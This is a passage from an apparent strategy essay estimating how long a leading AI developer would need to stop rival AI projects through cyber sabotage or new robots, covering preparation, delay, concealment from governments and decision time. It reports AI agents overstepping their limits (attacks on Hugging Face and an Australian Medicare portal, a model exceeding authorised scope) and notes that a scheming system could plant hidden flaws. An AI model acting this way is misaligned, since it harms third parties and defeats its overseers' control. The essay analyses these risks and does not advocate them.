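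The figures for nanotechnology are the least well supported. The one-month figure assumes that Yudkowsky is right and that only a few experiments must be done in sequence, while the middle case assumes a few hundred. For emulation, the low and middle cases are the lower and upper ends of Greenblatt and Larsen's estimate, because a project that needs so much money and political support seems more likely to run late than early.

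Building can overlap with validation, but only if the developer is willing to build what an unvalidated system designed. If the system is scheming, its designs could contain flaws that help it later, and engineers might not recognise them. Using equipment designed by people avoids most of this problem, which is another advantage of having the equipment beforehand.

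## Stopping rivals with software alone

A developer that stopped its rivals through their own computers could skip the construction stage, which takes 20 months in the middle estimate for new robots, because copies of a program cost almost nothing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe sabotaging an AI project as relatively easy, although they are discussing how governments might deter one another.

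Most past cyber operations took many months to prepare, and some victims were running normally again within a day. Judging whether a developer would gain time from such an operation requires separate estimates of preparation, execution, recovery and delay.

### Preparation, execution, recovery and delay

Preparation is the time from starting work on an operation until it is ready to launch. Execution runs from the launch until the victim's systems stop working. Recovery is the time the victim then needs to get them working again. The delay is how much later the victim reaches its goal because of the operation.

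Preparation and execution use up the developer's lead, and the rival's delay adds to it. People often equate this delay with the rival's recovery time, which is easier to observe. A rival that loses a data centre for two months may finish only one month late if its researchers spend that time on design work they would have had to do anyway. Another rival might have its computers running again in a day but lose three months because it has to restart a three-month training run.

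### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the best-known sabotage software, damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It took five years to develop, according to *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) by Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich. Its makers needed no new factory, but they calibrated the operation very carefully, which Maschmeyer thinks usually makes an operation extremely slow.

The plant enriched uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) estimated the damage from international inspectors' reports. Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009 and replaced about 1,000 of them around the end of that year. Up to 10% of centrifuges of this type break each year, so the plant lost slightly more in a few months than it might normally have lost in a year. Albright and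 colleagues thought Stuxnet was the likely cause but couldn't rule out faulty manufacturing.

Iran recovered from the cyberattack on its nuclear facility within months. Warrick's Washington Post story *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* reports that UN officials watched Iran dismantle more than a tenth of the centrifuges over six months and then bring in hundreds of new ones.

People still disagree about how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme. According to *Natanz Enrichment Complex*, a profile of the plant by NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, some Obama administration officials believed that Stuxnet set Iran's nuclear development back by 18 months to two years. Other assessments emphasise how quickly the plant recovered. Albright and colleagues found that its output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when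 the damage should have been at its worst, though output stayed far below what the machines were designed to produce.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. In a 2011 update quoted by the Iran Times, the same researchers concluded that Stuxnet had shut down many groups of centrifuges for months and slowed the plant's expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. Iran lost months in expanding the plant, but may have lost no time in building its stock of uranium.

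The loss could also have mattered later. The update estimated that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total. About 9,000 were installed and 1,000 had broken, which would have left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. A victim with plenty of spare parts can recover quickly from a first attack but be less able to recover from another.

Stuxnet took five years to develop and, on the highest estimate, delayed Iran's nuclear program by two. Its makers had enough time because Iran was still years from its goal. An AI developer with a lead of a few months would lose that lead long before similar software was ready.

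### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer argues that all such operations face a trilemma between speed, intensity and control. Speed depends on how long an operation takes to have an effect. Intensity combines how badly it affects each target with how many targets it affects. Control is the attacker's power over the target system and over what happens as a result. An attacker can usually improve one of these only by giving up some of the others.

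The trade-off arises because the attacker works secretly inside a system someone else designed. It takes time to learn how the system behaves, and an attacker in a hurry makes mistakes. Affecting more targets gives more people a chance to notice. Once the victim discovers the operation, it can usually shut the attacker out.

Maschmeyer tested the argument on five operations against Ukraine that investigators attribute to Russian-sponsored groups. He expected the trilemma to be weakest there, because Russia had skilled hackers, knew Ukrainian industry well and had years to improve. The table adds Stuxnet for comparison.

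| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran | 5 years | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced within months |
| Election computers, Ukraine, 2014 | 3 months | Service restored within 20 hours, before the vote |
| Power cut, western Ukraine, 2015 | 19 months | Power restored within 6 hours |
| Power cut, Kyiv, 2016 | 31 months | Power restored within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, Ukraine, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting loss of data, with damage far beyond the intended targets |
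| BadRabbit, Ukraine, 2017 | 12 months | Limited disruption that stayed under control |

The attackers behind the Kyiv power cut spent about 18,000 hours on preparation per hour of outage. Their tool could in theory have caused lasting damage and outages of a few days, but its most destructive part failed because they made an error.

NotPetya comes closest to what a decisive act would need. In six months, its makers produced malware that measurably reduced Ukraine's economic output, but they lost control of how far it spread. A developer that lost control in the same way could harm its own country or draw in governments it had meant to keep out of the conflict.

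Five operations are a small sample, and one group of hackers carried out four of them. NotPetya was also faster and larger than the two power cuts, so the evidence for the trilemma depends partly on counting its spread as a failure. Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer ignored several key factors when he concluded that cyber operations have limited usefulness. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that these operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more important and urgent. If he's right, they would tend to be less effective for a decisive act, which is both important and urgent.

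Timothy Neslony, a former American cyber operator, argues in *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is* (2026) that the trade-off comes from how armed forces organise the work. He writes that US Cyber Command has about 6,200 people in its operational teams, but only dozens can build and adapt their own tools during an operation. He says they consistently achieve speed, intensity and control together. He wants AI agents to take over the slow steps and pass the experts' skills on to everyone else.

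Neslony's case is strongest for short tasks that support other forces, such as locating a hostage within 30 minutes. He accepts that operations with major effects on well-protected targets, including Stuxnet and the Ukrainian power cuts, take months or years to develop. He also thinks cyber operations are rarely decisive on their own and work best when they speed up other forces. That would favour a government using its existing forces over a company with only software.

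### Which parts AI changes

The trilemma describes a trade-off at a given level of skill and effort. AI could raise that level, which would let an attacker work faster without giving up as much intensity or control. Maschmeyer allows for rare successes by hackers who are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky. AI might make such skill common, but an attacker would still need to be that lucky.

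AI should help most with speed, because much of the preparation consists of studying unfamiliar systems and writing programs. The median preparation time for the five Ukrainian operations was 12 months. Suppose AI does four-fifths of that work 20 times faster, and the remaining fifth consists of waiting for things the attacker can't hurry:

12 × (0.2 + 0.8/20) = 2.9 months

The split is invented, but it shows how waiting limits the time saved by faster thinking. The thinking now takes only two weeks, but the whole preparation still takes slightly longer than 84 days, the recent median lead between companies.

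AI could also raise intensity, since many copies of a system can work on many targets at once. But each extra target is another place where someone might discover the operation, and how soon they do depends on the defenders as well as the attacker.

AI could increase or reduce a developer's control over the operation. It could examine a target more thoroughly and catch errors like the one in Kyiv, but the developer would also have to control the AI. Maschmeyer points out that spies sometimes defect and that self-spreading programs sometimes escape their makers' control. An AI system that exceeded its authorised scope, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did in OpenAI's tests, would create the same kind of problem. A developer that chose software over robots would therefore still need validation.

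### What AI systems have managed so far

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the same test in 6 of 10 runs. With only ten runs of each version, chance could explain the difference. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 runs. That makes a real improvement more likely.

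AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt.

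A 12-hour task is still much less work than a major operation. If models could handle 12-hour tasks in May 2026 and that length kept doubling every 4.7 months, they would reach tasks that take a full working year (about 2,000 hours) in just under three years. They could easily get there sooner, because the 12 hours is a limit of the test set, not of the models. AISI warns that its curve isn't a forecast.

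The simulated networks are also easier targets than a rival AI company would be. They are small and undefended, the model starts with access to them, and it faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore can't say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI also reports how many tokens the model used rather than how many hours it took, so the tests don't measure how fast an attack would be.

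In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability in *Path to Astra*, its first model to receive that rating. It had first treated a model as "High", the level below, in February. The rating is a judgement about what a model could do, and doesn't estimate how long an operation would take or how long its victims would need to recover. Attackers can compromise real systems quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about three days, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

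Reliability matters as much as speed, because a decisive act has to work against every rival that could build a dangerous system. If there were five such rivals, each requiring a separate operation with the 60% success rate of the May test, all five operations would succeed 8% of the time. Even at 95% each, at least one would fail in almost a quarter of cases. A model that fails in a simulation can try again, but a failed real operation could warn the other four rivals.

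### Why a disruption might not last

The victims in Ukraine and Iran recovered quickly when they had something in reserve. Ukraine's election commission had backups, Ukrainian power companies could switch to manual control, and Iran had new centrifuges to install. An AI company also has reserves, and some are harder to take away than a power company's.

A trained model is a file, so a rival can keep copies in several places. As long as one copy survives and the rival has chips to run it, losing the others causes little delay. If the model has open weights, an operation against the company that made it would leave every downloaded copy untouched.

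Spare computing power shortens the delay further. A rival that loses half its capacity for four months loses two months' worth of computing. It can protect its most important project by stopping others, and it might also rent capacity elsewhere. Permanently damaging the chips would cause a longer delay, but the attacking developer would then have to stop the rival from replacing them.

A rival that expects an attack can also cut its most important systems off from outside networks. Stuxnet still reached the control systems at Natanz, which had no internet connection, but Albright and colleagues thought it could have taken months to get there from infected computers elsewhere in Iran. An AI that plans faster can't necessarily shorten that kind of delay. Isolation would also slow the rival's own researchers by cutting them off from outside services and data, so the threat of an attack might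 extend the leader's lead a little even if no attack came.

Sabotaging computers doesn't erase what the staff have learned. If a company spent a year on research before a three-month training run, losing the run sets it back about three months, not fifteen. Its engineers also learn from the attack. After a cyberattack cut power in Ukraine in 2015, grid operators knew how to respond, and when another attack hit Kyiv the next year, they restored power almost five times faster.

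A close rival will also be able to defend itself with AI nearly as good as the leader's. AISI notes that cyber defenders already report significant advances from recent models. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a developer 84 days ahead can handle tasks only 1.5 times as long as its rival can, and a developer seven months ahead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long. If the length doubled every month in a fast takeoff, a seven-month lead would mean tasks 128 times as long, and the rival's defences might be of little use.

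The delay could also last longer than the repairs. A victim may not trust its systems again until it has checked everything, and one that doesn't realise it is under attack may spend months looking for an ordinary fault. OpenAI paused its largest training run for 39 days in the summer of 2026 after discovering what its own agents had done. A company that found an intruder in its training systems might wait at least as long.

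No one knows how these effects would balance out for an AI project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) list the effectiveness of sabotage as an open question. They also ask how long a country would need to make AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability. The answers would help show how long a damaged project would take to recover. While these questions remain open, the claim that sabotage is relatively easy seems premature, at least if the goal is to stop a rival for long.

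### How long to allow

These figures are judgements. They measure time from when the system is capable enough to carry out the operation, and they exclude the time needed for validation and for deciding to act.

| Duration | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation and execution | 1 week | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| Delay to the rival | less than a day | 6 weeks | 2 years |

The two rows are separate estimates. A long preparation doesn't guarantee a long delay, as the power cuts in Ukraine showed.

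The one-week figure is based on the fastest Ukrainian operation, which took three months, and assumes that AI does all of the preparation 20 times faster. That leaves two or three days to carry out the attack. The middle case comes from the calculation in which a fifth of the work is spent waiting. The high case is close to the 31 months that the attackers spent on the Kyiv power cut. It assumes that the rival's AI improves its defences enough to cancel out the time the developer's AI saves.

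The low case for the delay matches the operations whose victims had backups or manual controls. The middle case is close to the 39 days that OpenAI kept its training run on hold, and the high case, two years, is the highest estimate for Stuxnet. The high case is especially uncertain because a centrifuge plant is a poor model for an AI company.

Some preparation could begin before the system is ready, using people or weaker AI. But Neslony says that access gained in advance is fragile and often unusable when it is needed. Victims also discovered three of the five operations against Ukraine early, according to Maschmeyer. The power companies noticed the intrusion months before the 2015 power cut and did nothing about it, but a developer couldn't count on a rival AI company being so careless.

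### What the delay does to the lead

A delaying act leaves the developer with a lead of L − t + d: the original lead, less the time the act takes, plus the delay. Suppose the rival is seven months behind, the average for Chinese models, and the operation takes three months. For a short delay of six weeks and a long delay of two years, the sums are:

7 − 3 + 1.5 = 5.5 months

7 − 3 + 24 = 28 months

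In the short case, the developer spends three months to gain six weeks. This helps only if the rest of its plan continues during those three months, and 5.5 months is far too short for the 20-month robot project. In the long case, the developer could finish the robots with eight months to spare if the rival didn't retaliate first.

A rival only 84 days behind would catch up about a week before the three-month operation was complete. The length of the delay would then make no difference, because the rival would already have a dangerous system. The developer could stop this rival in time only if it prepared faster than in the middle case.

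When there are several rivals, the one with the smallest value of L − t + d sets the remaining lead. Suppose the operation delays the Chinese rival by two years but misses an American company that is four months behind. The developer has 28 months before the first rival catches up but only one month before the second does:

4 − 3 + 0 = 1 month

A developer that repeated the operation to prolong a short delay might gain little extra time. The second power cut in Ukraine lasted about a fifth as long as the first. If each repeat caused a delay a fifth as long as the one before, an initial delay of six weeks would grow to no more than 7.5 weeks, however many repeats followed. Two power cuts are too few to establish this pattern, and the second was short partly because the attackers made a mistake. An AI that learned faster than the defenders could make each repeat more effective than the last,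 but it would have to keep doing so for as long as the developer needed to keep its rivals stopped.

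## Hiding the preparations and the rival's chance to strike first

Whether a developer is building robots or preparing sabotage software, another government may find out and intervene before the developer is ready. The developer then has only D + R, the time until that government discovers the preparations plus the time it needs to respond, even if the developer's lead, L, is longer. L and D + R can depend on different countries, because a country years behind the nearest rival in AI may still have good spies and strong armed forces.

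To keep its preparations secret, a leading AI company has to hide how capable its newest system is and what it plans to do with it. It can't hide that it has huge data centres and advanced models, and it doesn't need to, because rivals already know this.

### What could give the preparations away

Large construction projects are the hardest to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities only above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A national AI project could be far larger. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers one with the computing power of 27 million H100s, which would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants above 3 gigawatts have usually taken around five years to build, although government backing might shorten that.

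Even private researchers can track large datacenters. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch estimated the capacity of Meta's 691-megawatt Prometheus site in Ohio from aerial images, land-use maps and permits for gas turbines.

A satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, most of which presumably do ordinary work. A developer that needs only software can use the data centres it already has, so satellites would show nothing new, but one that builds or converts a factory should expect people to notice.

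Purchases leave records too. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. A software-only developer with enough chips avoids this exposure because it buys nothing unusual. A robot project can't avoid it, because making 100,000 robots would take about a fifth of the world's annual output of planetary reducers (a gearbox type), and the suppliers would wonder who was buying them.

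Preparing only in software doesn't protect against intrusion, since everything worth stealing is then on a computer. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state espionage organisations with more than 1,000 staff that can run operations for years. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* mentions one case in which attackers stole intellectual property from a top American technology company's AI data centre. If a rival is already inside the developer's network when the system becomes capable enough, D may be zero.

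Keeping a system private can also attract spies. Lohn (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos as an example in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Outsiders couldn't try it, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that the danger from insiders grows with the number of people who know a secret and with its importance. If each person who knows has a 1% chance per year of letting the secret reach a rival, a plan known to 20 people has a 90% chance of staying secret for six months. The chance is about 60% with 100 people and below 1% with 1,000. The 1% is invented, but the example shows why software makes secrecy easier. If AI systems did most of the work, a few dozen people might be enough, whereas a factory needs thousands, though even in a small group one well-placed person can reveal everything.

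According to *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, AI will make technical intelligence cheap but flood the world with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important. A rival might therefore pick up hints sooner but take longer to decide which to believe.

A project can also reveal its preparations by going quiet. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. An AI company that stopped releasing models, or moved its best researchers to a project nobody would discuss, would leave a similar gap, even if it worked only in software. The gap would be harder to interpret in 2026 than in 1942, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back models or paused work for safety reasons.

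### The Manhattan Project

The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 and tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, almost three years later. More than 100,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and most didn't know its purpose. Harry Truman didn't learn the details until he became president in April 1945, and the public learned of the project only after the bombing of Hiroshima.

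The Allies failed to keep their work on the atomic bomb secret from the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence obtained a British study of the bomb's feasibility in 1941, before the Manhattan Project existed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944, gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb before its first test. He didn't confess to British investigators until 1950. Most of the atomic spies acted out of political conviction. The Manhattan Project needed scarce physicists during a world war, so it couldn't be very selective.

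D had ended before the deadline's clock started, yet the project still succeeded. The Soviet Union was an ally at war with Germany and had no good way to stop the work, so it never responded in the way that R measures. It used the information from its espionage to speed up its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949, shortening the American lead.

An AI developer's secrets could be easier to steal than the Manhattan Project's, and quicker to use. A hostile government can break into the developer's computers from abroad, which was not possible at Los Alamos. The Soviets needed years to produce plutonium even after they had the bomb design, but a thief with enough chips can run a stolen model almost at once. However, a software-only act might need months of secrecy rather than the years the Manhattan Project needed, so a spy network that takes two years to reach the right person would be too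 late.

### Estimates of how much could stay hidden

Research on covert AI projects mostly estimates how much computing power someone could hide, and seldom how many months others would take to find it. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes one such estimate from a supplement to *AI 2040*. In that scenario, the United States and China agree to control AI chips, and China starts diverting some of them a year before the agreement begins. The supplement's 80% interval for how much China could obtain is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. This assumes that both sides carry out their plans competently and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The AI Futures Project's own staff had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

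*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten about the same scenario, says the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using only the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a training operation spread over many sites would be highly unlikely to stay secret under the international agreement MIRI proposes.

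These estimates all assume an agreement under which governments cooperate to find hidden chips. Without one, a search would probably take longer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expresses doubt that even inspections would find well-hidden data centres with strong security. But a frightened government may act on ambiguous evidence.

The estimates suggest that a developer couldn't prepare a decisive act in a secret data centre, because a cluster small enough to hide would be too weak. The developer would have to use large, publicly known sites and keep their purpose secret. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that this could change if the computing power needed for dangerous AI keeps falling. In that case, they expect searches for hidden chips to fail before the other controls do.

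### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and that the threat of sabotage would hold every state back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Other states would want to disable a superintelligence project because the state that builds it could dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't.

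Rivals could respond with anything from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, in the worst case, physical attacks and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They expect satellites to easily spot a government project in the desert, and they don't think burying it would help much. Underground data centres could take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones, and rivals could sabotage them during construction.

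MAIM matters for the deadline because a rival that expects a bid for dominance can prepare its response in advance. R would then be mostly the time the rival's leaders need to decide. A speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, expects the incentive to sabotage to rise steeply once AI does much of the research on AI. At that point, the leading developer might permanently lose its position after a setback. The speaker says nobody knows whether that would take days, weeks or months.

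### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman's Manhattan Trap starts from a belief of people who want to race, that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. If it could, the prospect that motivates the project might also lead a nuclear-armed rival to attack before it succeeds. The rival might prefer the risks of a limited attack to permanent subjection, especially if it doubts that the other side would respond with nuclear war.

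Keeping the research secret may not remove the danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival can keep pace if its spies can steal the research, but may turn to force if they can't.

They see three ways a state could race without a large risk of war, and find problems with all of them. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the rivals wouldn't be racing, and the state would have less reason to hurry. The state might mislead its rivals about its progress, but such a project needs so much energy, equipment and staff that this would probably fail. Or the rivals might think their own chance of winning was good enough to make an attack unnecessary, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

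A lead long enough to make a decisive act feasible is also the most likely to provoke a rival to attack first. A rival that is two months behind may not bother to attack, but it will soon have a dangerous system of its own, which leaves the developer little time to act. The developer would have plenty of time if the rival were three years behind, but the rival would then have the strongest reason to use force.

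Their argument concerns states that race openly or can't hide that they are racing. It applies less to a company while its rivals believe it is only selling chatbots. They cite a war game in which the states that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, but the players faced no real risk of nuclear war, so they may have been more willing to fight than actual governments would be.

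### Why a rival might fail to stop it

Rivals may not notice the preparations in time, particularly if the developer works only in software. They may also notice them but not believe the threat. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a post that models physical attacks on AI computing power, describes a possible reaction in which Beijing listens to advisers who consider advanced AI comparable to hypersonic missiles. A government with that view wouldn't risk a war over advanced AI.

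The same post explains why a response might come too late. Attacks do the most damage early, when the victim still depends on chips it has yet to receive, but the evidence that might justify an attack arrives later. In the model, attacks typically delay superintelligence by one to five years, and no attack in the final year delays it by more than three. A government could offset much of the loss by giving the surviving chips to its leading company, which nearly cancels the attack's effect in one scenario.

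Fear of escalation may be an even greater obstacle. An attack large enough to cause a delay of several years would have to hit dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country. According to the post, a Chinese attack on this scale is almost infeasible and would probably leave China further behind. The post therefore describes physical sabotage as a poor way to maintain a permanent stalemate.

A decisive act is easier to upset than that, because the rival only has to delay the developer by the length of its lead. Even a one-year delay would wipe out a seven-month lead. But the modelled delays don't apply directly, because they concern a system still in training, while a developer preparing a decisive act already has a trained system and can keep copies. Destroying chips at that stage would limit how much the developer could do with the system, but the developer would still have it. A rival that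 wanted the surest result would have to act before the developer had a trained system, when the rival had the least evidence.

None of these objections gives the developer a date it can rely on. Its rivals may have doubts or hesitate, but the developer won't know how much they have found out or what they have decided.

### Low and high values for the deadline

Two past confrontations suggest how long discovery and response can take. The Soviet Union began shipping forces to Cuba in July 1962. An American aircraft photographed the missile sites on October 14, and President Kennedy announced a naval blockade eight days later. Syria began building a secret reactor around 2001. Israel obtained photographs of it in March 2007 and bombed it six months later.

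Some discoveries lead to no attack. American officials considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The values below are judgements based on such cases.

| Duration | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discovery (D) | none | 3 months | 3 years |
| From discovery to response (R) | 1 week | 6 months | no response |

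The low value for discovery assumes that the rival already has a spy or an intruder in the right place. The middle value, three months, matches the Cuban case and is close to Heinonen's minimum for detecting a concealed Iranian violation. The high value, three years, is how long the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from the public. The time to discovery probably falls between the middle and high values for preparations in software alone, and between the low and middle values for new factories.

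The next table applies the deadline formula to three leads: the recent median between companies (84 days), the average American lead over China (seven months), and the 28 months that a developer would have after a very successful act of sabotage.

| D | R | D + R | 84-day lead | 7-month lead | 28-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week |
| none | 6 months | 6 months | 84 days | 6 months | 6 months |
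| 3 months | 1 week | 3.2 months | 84 days | 3.2 months | 3.2 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 84 days | 7 months | 9 months |
| 3 years | 1 week | 3 years | 84 days | 7 months | 28 months |

With an 84-day lead, discovery sets the deadline only in the first row, because in the others a competitor catches up before anyone can respond. Discovery sets the deadline in three of the five rows with a seven-month lead, and in four with a 28-month lead. Even with the 28-month lead, the developer has at most nine months unless it can keep the secret for more than three months.

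### What secrecy costs

Secrecy also lengthens the work. If a plan would take six months in the open and secrecy cuts the pace by a fifth, it would take seven and a half months. A developer with a seven-month lead would then fail even if nobody discovered the plan.

The leaders of the Manhattan Project argued about this trade-off. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each scientist to know only what their own job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director at Los Alamos, held open discussions among the scientists there because he thought they would solve problems faster. They probably did, but the discussions also let Fuchs learn more.

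Compartments can also hide dangers from the people who need to know about them. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant stored material in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because nobody had been allowed to tell them what they were handling. A visiting scientist from Los Alamos noticed the problem. Similarly, the people who test an AI system for dangerous behaviour might not know how the developer planned to use it, and so wouldn't test for the failures that mattered most.

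Outside checks would be even harder to arrange. Anthropic brought in METR to investigate after its own audits missed serious misbehaviour in 2026. But a developer with a secret plan couldn't show investigators everything without telling more people about the plan. It could employ its own critics, though they would depend on it for their jobs and information.

Katzke and Futerman add that isolated networks and constant surveillance might deter the best researchers, and that gathering a project in one secure place makes it easier to destroy in a single attack. A developer that kept its best system from customers would also lose income and perhaps useful training data. These measures could increase D by months, but the developer would have to adopt them well before the clock started, while it was still trying to stay ahead.

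## Deciding to act

A developer with a validated system and the equipment it needs still has to decide to use them. This stage runs from when the system is capable enough until someone with the authority orders the act. It includes any time before the developer realises what its system can do, because rivals keep catching up during that time too.

### The steps for a company and for a government

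A company first has to recognise that it has the capability. Its staff then have to convince the chief executive and the board, who will want to know how the act could fail and what would happen to the company afterwards. Its lawyers would point out that breaking into a competitor's computers or destroying its property is a crime in most countries unless a government authorises it. The company must therefore either break the law or tell a government, which might forbid the plan, take it over or deliberate over it first.

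A government starts with an intelligence assessment of how close its rivals are to a dangerous system and whether the act would stop them. Its lawyers look for a legal basis, its armed forces plan the operation and prepare for retaliation, and its diplomats decide which allies to tell. The leader then decides whether to act. Much of this work can overlap, and some can happen during validation, but a careful leader would wait for the results before giving the order.

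Leaders would also have to compare the act with the alternatives. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh describes three options for whoever leads during takeoff: race on and hand over to a superhuman AI, sabotage rivals, or make a deal with them. He thinks the first two are terrible and wants governments to start preparing for a deal.

Marsh also thought that, as of 2025, only a handful of people across all three branches of the US government understood what was going on in AI. He proposed a small congressional committee that could subpoena the heads of laboratories, and faster hiring of experts, so that officials wouldn't have to learn the basics during a crisis. The incidents of 2026 have since forced some heads of government to pay attention, but dealing with a hacked website does little to prepare them to decide whether to stop other countries'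 AI projects by force.

### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI's release of Astra shows how quickly a company can recognise a dangerous capability and decide what to do about it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability. The company had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

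Confirming the result took another 25 days, until September 1. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent ones. It began releasing the model on September 3 (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026), 27 days after the first warning.

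OpenAI could respond to the first results overnight because it had already written down what counts as Critical. Nobody has a benchmark or comparable threshold for the ability to stop every rival. Recognising that ability would probably take longer, unless the developer had prepared its own tests.

The 27 days are also a poor guide to how long a board would argue, because OpenAI spent much of that time strengthening safeguards. It then decided to release a product, which is its normal business, and it could restrict access to the most dangerous features and withdraw the model later. A board asked to approve something illegal and irreversible would have far more reason to hesitate.

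Companies can also be slow to notice what their systems have already done. OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI took much longer to discover that one of its agents, while researching medical spending, had hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

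| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the security flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
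| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

By the time anyone in the Australian government noticed the email, 84 days had passed, which is the recent median lead between companies. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of agent runs, which may explain much of the first delay. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the government. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called this "way too long".

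Nobody involved treated the breach as an emergency. OpenAI reported it to an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency rated it as low impact because it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. A company would watch a system meant for a decisive act much more closely, and would presumably contact a senior official directly. But the agency spent its first days checking that OpenAI's claim was true, and a government would also need time to check a claim that an AI system could stop every rival, which would be much harder to verify than a flaw in a website.

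### Hiroshima, Abbottabad and Osirak

Governments have taken anything from three weeks to several years over grave decisions to use force, and in one case they never went ahead.

| Case | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima | First nuclear test, July 16, 1945 | Bombing, August 6, 1945 | 21 days |
| Raid on Osama bin Laden | CIA finds his compound, August 2010 | Raid, May 1, 2011 | about 9 months |
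| Israeli strike on the Osirak reactor | First planning, 1978 | Strike, June 7, 1981 | about 3 years |
| American nuclear monopoly | First nuclear test, July 1945 | First Soviet test, August 1949 | 4 years, with no attack on the Soviet programme |

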